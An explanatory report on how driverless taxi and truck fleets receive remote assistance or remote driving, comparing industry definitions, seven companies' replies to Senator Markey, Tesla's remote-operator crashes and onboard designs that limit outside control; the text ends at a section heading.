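# Outside Control of Driverless Vehicle Fleets: Who Can Take Over, How It Is Prevented and How the Claim Can Be Checked

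## What is a remotely supported driverless fleet, and what counts as taking control?

A driverless fleet is a group of taxis, shuttles or trucks that carry people or goods on public roads with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software on board, drives each vehicle. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates 4,000 such vehicles in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

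These fleets also depend on remote staff and servers to send vehicles to customers, supply new software, and help when the ADS meets something it cannot resolve. In February 2026, when Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, about 70 of its remote helpers were on duty worldwide at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one helper for roughly 43 vehicles, too few for each vehicle to have its own remote driver.

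Companies in this business often say that nobody outside can take control of their vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, went further in its reply to questions that US Senator Edward Markey put to the industry in February 2026. It said that neither its own staff nor "external actors" can remotely control one of its trucks on the road (Aurora, 2026). How much that rules out depends on how outside messages reach the vehicle's steering and brakes, and on what "control" means.

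### One request for help, there and back

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a robotaxi that reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern and it is unclear which lane they close. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of the onboard software into three stages called Sense, Plan and Act. In Sense, the automated driving system (ADS) turns camera and laser-scanner data into a model of the surroundings and predicts where other road users will go. In Plan, it chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed. In Act, a controller turns that plan into commands for the computers that work the steering, brakes and motor.

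At the cones, the ADS cannot settle on a plan with enough confidence, so it sends a request with a question and a live view of the scene. According to Motional's reply to Markey, a Motional robotaxi first comes to a safe stop and also sends the plan it proposes to follow. The data leave through two more parts of the vehicle. The gateway is the onboard computer that filters messages between the vehicle's connected parts and its driving controls, and the modem is the radio that links the vehicle to the mobile network. Manufacturers arrange these parts differently, but the boundary between the connected parts and the driving controls matters in every design because outsiders can reach the modem from a distance.

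The mobile network carries the request to the back end, the company's servers that exchange data, commands and software with the fleet. Software there picks a person to answer. Waymo matches each request with a free agent certified for that kind of task, who returns to a common pool afterwards. The agent's console shows live video from the exterior cameras, which the agent can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle has detected. The agent then names the closed lane, asks for a particular lane, or draws a path. Software at the console may rework this input before sending it, for instance by joining a few clicked points into a continuous line.

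The answer travels back through the servers, the network, the modem and the gateway to the ADS. The ADS then runs an onboard check, comparing the suggestion with what the sensors show at that moment. If the suggestion passes, the ADS plans the movement and sends its own commands to the steering and brakes. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and says the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes seconds. Most of the time the ADS has resolved the situation before anyone answers. If the connection fails, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable stop, ideally out of traffic.

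The same servers and modem can also carry messages that no vehicle requested, such as a new destination, a command to unlock the doors or a software update. Descriptions of remote help tend to omit these messages.

### Assistance and driving

The usual definitions come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. They are based on the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. The task does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

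SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines remote assistance as a person elsewhere giving a driverless vehicle "information or advice" after some event so that it can continue its trip. The automated driving system (ADS) still performs the whole driving task. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all of" the driving task, or of the fallback response to a failure, by a person at a distance. A remote driver can overrule the ADS on steering and speed. In one of the standard's examples of assistance, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. An example of remote driving is a person steering a delivery vehicle back to its yard by wireless link after it has broken down and parked itself beside a campus road.

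The same manoeuvre can involve either remote driving or remote assistance. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) contrasts two ways of getting a vehicle past an obstruction. A person who performs the passing manoeuvre from afar is driving, while a person who sends instructions that the vehicle carries out on its own is assisting.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group attached to SAE, describes remote assistance in its best practice as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle" (AVSC, 2023). Such advice can still lead a vehicle somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. In an example that the consortium's director gives in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, temporary lane lines lead onto the shoulder of a road, where the ADS does not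 normally drive. The ADS follows them after the assistant confirms that it may.

British usage separates remote assistance from remote driving differently than SAE does. The British Standards Institution's (BSI) vocabulary for automated vehicles followed SAE closely until 2023. The April 2023 version excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance (BSI, 2023). Its definition of remote driving covers any one of steering, braking, releasing a brake or accelerating from beyond line of sight. It also covers watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". BSI adapted the wording from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The Law Commission's *Remote driving* (2023) considers a vehicle that steers itself while a distant person watches for hazards and stands ready to apply an emergency brake. It concludes that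 this person performs part of the driving task and so is driving.

The SAE and British definitions are closer than they look, but the difference matters for fleets. SAE also treats watching the road as part of driving. In its own example, a person who parks a car by holding down a button on the key fob, and lets go when a dog runs into the car's path, is a remote driver because the parking system needs somebody to watch. But SAE assigns roles by the vehicle's design and its accompanying instructions. If a company builds a vehicle whose ADS performs the whole driving task, and also employs people to watch the screens with a stop button at hand, those people arguably perform no part of the task under J3016. Under the British wording they are driving, whether or not the vehicle needs them.

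Shi and colleagues, who work at German research institutes, universities and suppliers, propose a technical test in place of job descriptions. If the vehicle uses the outside input in its Sense or Plan stage, the person is assisting. If the input goes straight to the Act stage, to controllers or actuators, the person is driving. An operator can therefore use a steering wheel and still only be assisting. For example, the operator might turn the wheel to show a way around a shadow that the ADS has mistaken for an obstacle, and the vehicle might use this input only as information that the shadow is harmless. Classifying a system requires knowing what the onboard software does with the input, which a visit to the control room alone cannot show.

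The terms remain unsettled, and sources classify a remote stop differently. SAE and BSI class real-time braking by a distant person as remote driving. Shi and colleagues count it as assistance when an operator deactivates a faulty vehicle on their own initiative, and they cite earlier work that puts safe stops and deactivation into a separate class called remote intervention. The European Union uses "remote intervention" for the work of a person outside the vehicle who may take on an onboard attendant's tasks but "shall not drive", according to the regulation quoted by DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry. "Remote support" is looser still, and includes temporary driving in BSI's *Intelligent transport systems — Remote support for low speed automated driving systems*.

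Some critics think the distinction between advising and driving makes the companies look better than they should. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, accepts that Waymo's assistants are not full teleoperators, but argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense". "Advice" is a fair word if the ADS's onboard check reliably rejects bad suggestions, but if the ADS tends to follow whatever path it receives, the agent's choice largely determines the vehicle's movement.

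### The powers an outsider might hold

Since the labels are contested, it is safer to ask what an outsider can make the vehicle do. The table is ordered roughly from least to most involvement in the driving. Neither vocabulary contains such a list, but the entries follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Power | Under SAE International's terms | Under BSI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the cameras and vehicle data | Driving only if the person thereby performs part of the driving task | Driving if the person stands ready to intervene at once for safety |
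| Answer a question about the scene | Assistance | Assistance |
| Suggest a path | Assistance, as long as the ADS does the driving | Assistance, on the same condition |
| Change the destination, unlock doors, stop the vehicle or reboot it | A new destination is dispatch; real-time braking is driving; doors and reboots fall outside | Braking is driving; doors and reboots fall outside |
| Move the vehicle at walking pace | Driving, if the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Driving, on the same condition |
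| Drive it | Driving | Driving |
| Replace its software | Neither term applies | Neither term applies |

Companies allow different combinations of these. Tesla's reply to Markey covers nearly all of them except new software: its staff can change a path or a destination, lock and unlock doors, reboot systems, nudge the car forward or back and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Remote driving happens on public roads. Tesla's crash reports to the US road safety regulator include five collisions after a remote operator took over, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

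The table is not ordered by harm. Driving one car remotely takes one person's full attention, and the car may enforce a low speed limit. A stop command that the back end can send to every vehicle at once could block a city's streets without anyone steering a car remotely.

Neither vocabulary covers replacing the software, because both deal with people who advise or drive in real time, and an engineer who sends an over-the-air update (new software that reaches the vehicle by radio) does neither. But the update may alter every other row of the table. It could weaken the onboard check, raise a speed limit or add a remote-driving function that the vehicle never had. The usual barrier is code signing, which adds a cryptographic mark so that the vehicle can recognise software approved by the holder of a secret key. Whoever controls that key and the means of distributing updates has more power over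 the fleet than any remote assistant.

Aurora bases its denial on the design of the ADS, which does not allow remote control of steering, braking or accelerator. This is a sound argument against remote driving, even at walking pace, because an intruder who breaks into an assistant's console cannot use a function that does not exist. But it does not rule out watching or suggesting a path, as Aurora's own staff do every day, and it does not cover a software change, which might alter the design. May Mobility told Markey equally firmly that its assistants have no ability to "drive, control, or take over" a vehicle, and explained in the same letter that they can approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Both statements can be true, because the claim that nobody can take control applies only to particular rows of the table, and the people who make it rarely say which.

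### Who the outsiders are

Here, an outside operator is any person or system off the vehicle that can send it something it acts on, with or without permission. Some are the company's own staff, such as Aurora's remote specialists, who are all employees in Texas and Pennsylvania. Others are contractors. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, where vendor companies oversee them under Waymo's supervision.

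The vehicle's manufacturer and its software suppliers get less attention. Robotaxis often combine the work of several firms. Motional's system drives a Hyundai Ioniq 5, for example, and Nuro develops a driving system for other firms' vehicles. Any firm that maintains software on board may have a way to change it. These firms' engineers don't answer requests for help, so counts of remote assistants leave them out.

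Authorities may also be able to take control. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, but police and rescue crews can get an on-screen joystick if they call Tesla's support line and show a badge, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). The support line is a point of control because permission comes from outside the car, even though the officer sits inside. Under J3016, an officer who only announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, even if the ADS responds.

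Intruders have no permission at all. The Law Commission names terrorists among the people who might want to misuse a remotely driven vehicle. Insiders who abuse genuine access are harder to guard against, because what they send looks legitimate.

Four computer security terms help explain which defences work against which attackers. Encryption scrambles a message so that only the holder of the right key can read it, which protects against eavesdropping on the mobile network. Authentication requires proof of identity before a system accepts anything. In mutual authentication, the vehicle and the server each prove their identity, so an impostor can't pose as either. Least privilege means giving each account only the powers its owner's work requires. Waymo, for instance, gives each agent access only to the functions that agent is certified to use. Encryption and authentication do little against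 a dishonest employee with a real login, but least privilege limits what that employee can do.

The fourth term is the threat model, which states who might attack, what access they have and what they must not achieve. A threat model for the claim "nobody can take control" would have to specify whether "nobody" includes the engineer with the signing key, and whether "control" includes stopping the whole fleet.

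## What can a company's own remote staff make its vehicles do?

The companies gave their fullest public answers in early 2026, after the US Senate started asking. At a Senate commerce committee hearing on self-driving cars on 4 February, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said that the driving controls are in a layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that its remote assistants give the cars input but do not drive them, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*.

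When Senator Andy Kim asked about cybersecurity, Moravy described layers of control and said that loading firmware onto a Tesla takes a two-person key. Peña said that Waymo's design protects safety-critical systems from external actors. Both men seem to have had intruders in mind, and an employee at a company console is a different case. Moravy's written statement, *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), does not mention remote staff, and says Tesla aims for cars that do all the driving "without any need for human intervention".

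Seven weeks later Tesla told Senator Edward Markey in writing that its remote staff can take direct control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. An operator in Austin or Palo Alto who does this is reaching the driving controls from outside the vehicle. Tesla could answer that the ADS has to grant access first. That may be true, but it is a claim about who has permission to use the controls, which is much weaker than what the senators heard. Peña's statement has held up better, with one exception that Waymo disclosed two weeks after the hearing.

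### What the companies allow

Markey had written to seven companies on 3 February, the day before the hearing: Tesla, Waymo, the truck developer Aurora, the robotaxi firms Motional and Zoox, the software developer Nuro, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles with transit authorities. He asked what remote staff may do, where they work, how often they step in and which crashes they had played a part in. Aurora and Waymo replied on 17 February, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox on 3 March, and Tesla on 26 March.

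| Company | What staff may advise | Who may move the vehicle from afar, and within what limits | Where staff work | What the company withheld, besides how often staff step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Specialists answer a truck's request with information or advice | Nobody | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | Staff numbers, communication delay, its written policies |
| May Mobility | Agents approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest alternatives | Nobody | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Any crashes involving remote advice, its policies |
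| Motional | Agents approve a plan, suggest another path, or direct the car to move or stop | Nobody; the ADS carries out each manoeuvre | Las Vegas | Staff numbers, its policies |
| Nuro | Assistants give "limited, structured input" | Nobody, while the vehicle is in driverless mode | US centres, cities not given | Staff numbers, its policies, most operating detail |
| Tesla | Operators advise, or change the path or destination | Operators may nudge the car a short way; as a last resort they take control at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph | Austin; Palo Alto | Staff numbers, communication delay, crashes involving remote staff, its policies |
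| Waymo | Agents answer questions and suggest paths, each within their certification | Specially trained US agents only, at 2 mph with fixed steering angles; unused outside training as of February 2026 | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | Crashes involving remote advice, its policies, system limits |
| Zoox | "Tacticians" assess the scene or suggest a path | Nobody | Several US centres, cities not given | Staff numbers, its policies |

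Five of the seven companies deny any remote driving, but their denials differ in strength. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Zoox all say that their staff cannot drive the vehicle remotely. Motional adds that its ADS "cannot cede driving authority to a remote operator". Nuro says only that its assistants "do not directly drive vehicles" and that its ADS is the only driver whenever the vehicle is in driverless mode. It did not tell Markey whether the vehicle has another mode in which someone could drive it remotely. If it does, a rule against using that mode would not by itself stop someone with a stolen login.

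Even staff who only advise a vehicle can move it quite a long way. A Motional agent may ask for two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. Near an emergency scene, the agent may direct the car to move or stop. The car makes the manoeuvre itself and does not carry it out if it detects an object in the way.

Motional's agents can also influence its vehicles more slowly, through training data. The company told Markey that path plans its staff have reviewed can be used to train the ADS to manage without help. An agent's habits could therefore spread to cars that agent never assisted. Motional presents this training as a safety benefit, and it probably is one, but the company has to check the quality of the advice both on the road and before training on it.

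Companies also differ in what their remote staff can see and whether staff can start an intervention themselves. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, and their simplest jobs include checking whether a car is occupied or dirty. Zoox's tacticians monitor the fleet, but the company says they do not get involved until a car requests help. Motional's agents can see through the exterior cameras but cannot see or hear the cabin, while Tesla's operators can talk with riders. Tesla says its operators cannot connect to cars at will and that its software assigns them each case.

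*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the summary of the replies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, emphasises that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad. Those in the Philippines hold local driving licences, not American ones, which Markey's office thinks is dangerous because road rules differ. Waymo answers that it trains these agents on the rules of the places where the cars drive, and that only its US-based event response team handles the most complex tasks. The division of tasks matters more for control than the licences do, because the Philippine staff cannot use the one Waymo tool that makes a car move on a person's prompt. Waymo did not tell Markey whether those staff may suggest paths.

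### Tesla's last resort

Tesla is the only one of the seven that openly allows remote driving. Its letter describes direct control as a last resort for moving a car that has stopped somewhere awkward, so that nobody has to wait for police or a Tesla employee to move it. Milder tools come first, including a nudge forward or back, but Tesla does not give the nudge's speed or distance.

The vehicle enforces fixed limits on direct control by remote staff, called a safety envelope. According to Tesla's letter, these limits cover speed, acceleration, connection quality and the health of the car's systems. Tesla gives two different starting conditions. In one answer operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, and in another they can begin only "from a stationary position". Somebody testing the claim would need to know which rule the software enforces, because a car that accepts a takeover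 while rolling gives an outsider slightly more opportunity than one that has to stop first.

Tesla also wrote that remote staff help only when the ADS or a rider requests it. But according to its own crash reports, the request in the July 2025 and January 2026 crashes described below came from a safety monitor, an employee riding in the car. Tesla's brief accounts of those crashes do not mention whether the operator tried advice or a new route before taking over, so they do not show whether the last-resort rule was in force or whether staff followed it.

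### Waymo's tool for the shoulder

Waymo told Markey that it "has not used remote driving" and that none of its staff can start driving a car remotely. In the same answer, it described a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent in the United States could prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

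Under SAE International's definitions, whether this is remote driving depends on whether the ADS still monitors the road and can stop for an obstacle while the car moves. The agent decides that the car should move, and when, and the car creeps in a direction that the tool has fixed beforehand. If the ADS is still monitoring the road, the agent has given an instruction and the ADS is driving, but if the agent has to monitor it, the agent is performing part of the driving task. Waymo wrote that its ADS stays in charge during ordinary remote assistance, but it did not say the same of this tool. In either case, the possible harm is small because the angles are fixed and the car moves at 2 mph, less than a metre a second.

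Waymo built its tool to get a stopped car out of a lane of fast traffic, where it endangers everyone behind it. The Tesla whose remote operator hit a tree stump was on a dead-end residential street, and Waymo mentioned no such use for its tool. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) therefore overstates the similarity when it says that Waymo's exception describes "almost exactly" the Tesla's situation. The comparison is still useful for showing how much freedom each company gives its staff, since a Tesla operator can steer but a Waymo agent cannot choose an angle.

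### Five crashes under remote control

US operators must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Tesla's reports up to October 2026 give these details of its five collisions under remote control.

| Date | Place | Speed | What the car hit | Did Tesla code the driver as remote? |
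|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 mph | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | No |
| January 2026 | Austin | 9 mph | A temporary barricade at a construction site | No |
| May 2026 | Houston | 2 mph | A tree stump on a grassy slope | Yes |
| August 2026 | Dallas | about 0.4 mph | An SUV parked on a residential street | Yes |
| August 2026 | Austin | about 1 mph | A dumpster in an alley | Yes |

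A safety monitor was on board in both crashes. In the July 2025 crash, the car had stopped at the right side of the street and was not moving on. The operator took over, accelerated, turned left across the road and drove over the kerb into the fence. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces a condensed version of the report. The January crash happened at 3:44 in the morning, according to *Report 13781-14043* (Platform Aeronaut, 2026), a copy of the NHTSA record. The safety monitor had asked for help with navigation, and the operator took over the stationary car and drove it straight into the barricade, scraping the front left wing and a tyre.

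Tesla wrote that the car in the Houston crash had stopped on a dead-end road and "entered a grassy slope" while staff were supporting the ADS remotely. The "remote assistance operator" kept trying to recover the car and hit a tree stump that was hidden from view. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) also shows that Tesla marked the ADS as engaged and the operator as remote, so it is unclear who was driving when the car left the road. Tesla described the operator's role as assistance, although its own coding identified a remote person as the driver.

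The August crashes were less severe. In Dallas, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and it touched the SUV when the operator eased it forward. In Austin, an operator was moving a car between a utility pole and a dumpster. UA.News, citing a later count by Electrek, reports that both crashes caused only property damage and that neither car had passengers.

All five speeds were below the 10 mph cap that Tesla described to Markey, so the speed limit held as far as these reports show. However, Tesla has not disclosed when it introduced the cap, and the July 2025 crash came eight months before the letter. The low speeds kept damage slight, but the cap did not stop operators from driving into things. In every case the car hit a stationary object, such as a fence or a parked SUV, that the ADS would normally be expected to avoid. Either the car does not apply its own obstacle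 checks to a remote driver's commands, or the checks missed these objects at close range. Tesla did not say which in its letter. An outsider with an operator's powers would benefit if the checks are off, so whether they are off is a more useful question for a tester than the number of crashes.

The public learned of the July and January crashes late. Electrek reports that Tesla was the only ADS operator to ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of every robotaxi crash as confidential business information, which it did until May 2026. Tesla argued that disclosure would harm it financially. Its letter also did not answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part, although two had already happened. After Tesla dropped the redactions, Alvarez labelled other road users as the cause of eight of the 17 crashes, the ADS as the cause of seven and remote operators as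 the cause of two.

How a company fills in the forms also affects what a search of the crash data finds. A search of NHTSA's data for remote operators in the spring of 2026 would have found none, because Tesla did not use that code until a later crash in Houston. The accounts of earlier crashes mention a "teleoperator", but only in the free text, which Tesla had been redacting.

### How often staff step in

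Markey asked the seven companies how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and in what share of them a person's input changes the vehicle's plan. None disclosed either figure, so outsiders cannot work out how often remote staff influence a driverless vehicle or how often a remote takeover ends in a crash.

The companies gave various reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request remote help. Aurora replied that the frequency varies. May Mobility wrote that the industry has no standard measure, so its numbers could mislead. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests is irrelevant, because its ADS requests a second opinion even when it could confidently proceed, and usually resolves the question before anyone replies. Tesla did not answer the question. Senator Edward J. Markey's office treats the refusals as evidence that the companies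 are hiding how autonomous their cars are.

Waymo's objection about requests is reasonable, because a cautious system that asks about every oddly parked van will make many requests and depend on few of them. But the objection applies only to the first half of Markey's question. The share of sessions in which a human changed the plan would be a fair measure of how far staff direct the fleet, and Waymo could presumably calculate it, since it logs every interaction. Rivals could use the number to judge Waymo's progress, which is a reason to give it to a regulator in confidence.

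Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. It did not give the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't show whether its staff were handling fewer of these obstacles. If the total had grown fifteenfold, they would be handling about as many as before.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty in February 2026, when its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. If every agent worked without a pause, that would come to at most about 10 seconds of human attention per mile. The true figure is certainly lower, because agents wait between requests and do other jobs. That is too little for someone to be secretly driving each car, but it leaves room for frequent small interventions, since a single exchange takes only seconds.

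The available figures for Tesla don't include the number of remote takeovers, so the rate of crashes per takeover is unknown. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but takeovers without a crash generate no crash report. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be alarming, while five in 5,000 might be tolerable for a manoeuvre at parking speed. The fleet was small, with about 26 active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston in June 2026, according to tracking data that Electrek cites. If all of those cars had run daily since July 2025, with one takeover per car every second day, there would have been only about 5,000 takeovers. The actual crash rate could therefore be quite high, but this estimate is rough because the fleet's size changed and the takeover frequency is assumed.

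Five of the 36 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported by October, about one in seven, happened under remote control. This share does not measure risk, since it depends as much on how often other drivers hit Teslas as on what the remote operators do. NHTSA cautions that it does not adjust its crash data for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive, and that the data cannot show which manufacturer is safer.

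### Outside the letters, and since

Markey did not write to any Chinese company, so his inquiry produced no account of what remote staff can do at Baidu, Pony.ai or WeRide, three of China's main robotaxi developers. The closest thing in the replies is Waymo's remark that it had never used remote teleoperation, "unlike other U.S. and Chinese companies". Waymo is a competitor and did not name the companies in that remark, so it is poor evidence about any one of them, but it is a reason to ask the Chinese operators the same questions.

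Practice at the seven companies has changed somewhat since the spring. Tesla now publishes its crash accounts and labels remote operators in its crash data, and the August crashes show that its staff still drive cars remotely. The Straits Times reported that Motional has taken the safety drivers out of its Las Vegas robotaxis. When Motional answered Markey in March, its cars typically still had a person on board who could overrule a bad suggestion from a remote agent. Now the ADS alone has to catch the agents' mistakes. Waymo's statement that the shoulder tool had never been used outside training predates a one-third increase in its fleet.

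## How can a vehicle accept outside help without handing over the driving?

All seven companies that answered Markey let outside messages influence what their vehicles do next, including the six that say their staff do not drive the vehicles remotely. Their designs differ in how far such a message can get toward the steering and brakes before something on board stops or changes it. The designs in use and those researchers propose fall roughly into four groups.

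| Design | What enters the vehicle | What the vehicle checks | What comes out | What the operator loses when the vehicle is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No driving channel | Answers, facts about the scene, destinations | Whether the message is of a kind it accepts | A changed picture of the scene or a new goal, from which the ADS plans | If the extra facts do not help, someone must go to the vehicle |
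| Tested advice | A suggested lane, path or manoeuvre | The suggestion against current sensor data | A movement that the ADS plans, delays or refuses | If the ADS refuses every suggestion or has itself failed, someone must go to the vehicle |
| Direct control inside a safety envelope | Steering, accelerator and brake commands | Speed, acceleration, link quality, vehicle health | The operator's own manoeuvre, slow and short | Little, if a safe place is near |
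| Full remote driving with an automatic stop | A continuous stream of driving commands | Whether the link still works | The operator's own driving at traffic speed | Little while the link holds; without it the vehicle stays where it stopped |

A vehicle can both lack a channel for remote driving and check the advice it receives. May Mobility told Markey that its agents have no access to the drive-by-wire system, the electronics that turn commands into steering, braking and acceleration. Its ADS must also validate each suggestion. That check has to judge every scene correctly, including ones its designers never foresaw, while the lack of a channel prevents remote driving without relying on any such judgment.

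The vehicle itself has to lack any channel for remote driving. If a company removes the button from the agents' screens but leaves the function in the car for its engineers, an intruder who can send messages without using those screens can still use that function.

Advice also varies in how much of the vehicle's movement it decides. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, list four kinds from earlier research. An assistant may correct what the vehicle perceives, for instance by marking an object as harmless; work out a path with the onboard software; set waypoints for the vehicle to pass through; or supply a complete trajectory. An assistant who supplies the trajectory has chosen nearly everything, so the outcome depends much more on the onboard check than when the assistant only labels an object.

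A short menu of commands keeps the input narrow. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed a tablet interface on which an operator taps instructions such as "bypass from left". Fourteen experienced remote operators tried a 175-screen prototype with three situations: police blocking the road, a merge into heavy traffic, and an obstacle in the way. No vehicle carried out their commands, so the study tested whether people can use such a menu, not whether a car would follow it safely. An intruder could also do less with a menu than with a tool for drawing any line on the road. But the software chooses which commands to offer based on why the vehicle is stuck, so the design assumes that the vehicle can usually recognise the reason. Tener and Lanir also keep a steering wheel and pedals at the same desk for cases that commands cannot resolve, and a vehicle that accepts input from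 that wheel can again be driven from outside.

### Testing a suggestion on board

At the construction site described earlier, the vehicle has sent its question about the cones and an agent has opened the request. The vehicle may already have stopped. Motional says its exchanges typically take place at a standstill or at very low speed. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence in which the operator can approve or reject a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, suggest another, or release a stopped vehicle to resume driving by itself.

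Suppose the agent draws a path around the cones. The vehicle's planner then has to check that the vehicle can physically follow the path, that the path is free of objects, and that it will stay free for the seconds the movement takes. May Mobility's ADS, for example, can reject a suggestion, adjust it or delay it.

In an example from Waymo, a car received a suggested path from a remote agent but waited because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in that path. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed that it merge back onto the road, and it did. The path was empty when the suggestion arrived, so a check for objects already on it would have found nothing. The car had to predict where the cyclist was going to know that it should wait.

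The timing of the check matters as much as its content. An agent sees a picture that is a fraction of a second old, then takes a few seconds to decide. In three seconds, a car at 30 mph covers about 40 metres. Motional therefore has the ADS evaluate the scene at the moment of execution, and May Mobility's system blocks expired commands. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with the actual scene, even if the agent was watching stale video.

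If the ADS rejects a suggestion, the agent can offer another. If nothing works, the vehicle stays where it is until field staff reach it. Waymo's roadside crews then drive it away manually.

The check on outside advice is only as good as the vehicle's own information. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), an international standard for remote support of slow driverless vehicles on fixed routes, includes a scenario in which a shuttle needs to leave a bus bay but its sensors do not cover enough of the road behind it. A remote assistant looks through additional cameras and advises that it is safe to start. In another scenario, at a junction without traffic lights, the shuttle cannot see far enough to the sides to enter. The ADS still does the driving in both scenarios, so this counts as assistance, but it has no data of its own to check what the assistant reports about traffic it cannot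 see.

Robotaxis with sensors on every side are better placed than these shuttles, but they face a similar problem when they have to interpret a scene, such as which lane the cones close or whether a police officer is waving at them. An onboard check can find that a path runs into a parked van, but it has much less information for detecting that the agent has misunderstood the officer if the path is clear. An ADS that tests every suggestion for collisions may therefore still follow one that is wrong for another reason.

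### Direct control inside limits

Tesla's safety envelope lets a person steer and relies on fixed conditions to limit the consequences. Each condition addresses a different danger.

- **A standing start.** The operator can begin only when the car has stopped, or nearly stopped, since Tesla's letter gives both versions. If the rule holds, nobody can take a car away from the ADS at motorway speed, which is the worst thing an intruder could do with this function.
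- **A speed limit.** The cap of 10 mph limits both the force of a collision and the distance the car covers before anyone notices a mistake.
- **An acceleration limit.** A car that can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared reaches 10 mph in under a second and about 2 metres. At 1 metre per second squared it needs 4.5 seconds and 10 metres, which gives the operator time to see that it is going the wrong way. Tesla has not published its figure.
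- **Connection quality.** The system verifies the link before accepting commands, so that nobody starts to drive by a frozen or late picture.
- **Vehicle health.** The system also confirms that the car is in working order before it accepts commands.

Tesla adds that the ADS must grant access and that the car's situation may rule out some functions. It does not mention a maximum duration, a rule for a link that fails during a manoeuvre or a check for obstacles, although its remote operators have hit stationary objects five times. Tesla presents its conditions as examples, so the list may be incomplete.

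ISO's standard is stricter and more explicit. It limits remote driving to 6 km/h (just under 4 mph) and 60 seconds, so a remote driver can move the vehicle at most 100 metres. The drive must start and end at a standstill, and the ADS cannot be active at the same time. If the system offers both assistance and remote driving and cannot determine which is appropriate, it requests assistance first. Onboard equipment monitors the connection throughout and stops the vehicle if the link no longer meets the requirements. The standard covers vehicles that travel no faster than 32 km/h on predefined routes, so Tesla's robotaxis fall outside it. It is still a useful comparison, because a car at Tesla's cap has about seven times the kinetic energy it would have at ISO's.

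A vehicle could also apply an obstacle check to the remote driver's own commands. Hans and Walter describe this as shared control, in which the vehicle tests each input against goals such as avoiding a collision and overrides or adapts any input that fails. But vehicles often need rescuing because their software has misread something. If a car stops because it mistakes a shadow for a wall, an obstacle check based on the same perception will also stop the remote driver there. Developers therefore have a reason to weaken the check during a recovery, while a person with a poor view is steering.

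### Why the car should enforce the limit

Suppose that only the operator's console enforces the 10 mph cap. An honest operator cannot exceed the cap, because the console will not send a faster command. But someone who alters the console or sends messages from a compromised server can exceed it, because the car will carry out any command it receives. If the car itself enforces the cap, it discards or reduces any command above 10 mph, whoever sent it.

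Having the car enforce the limits also helps when nobody is attacking. The car directly measures its speed, the state of its brakes and the time since the last message arrived, while the console gets only a delayed report of them and can't stop anything once the link fails. Testing is also simpler, because an examiner can send one car on a closed track a command above the limit and see what it does, without inspecting every desk and server that might send one.

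Tesla's statement that its checks come "before accepting any commands" suggests that the car does the checking, although the letter does not name the computer responsible. A software update could remove even a limit that the car enforces. Such a limit also applies to each car separately, so an intruder could move a thousand cars into junctions at 9 mph without any car exceeding its speed limit.

### What delay does

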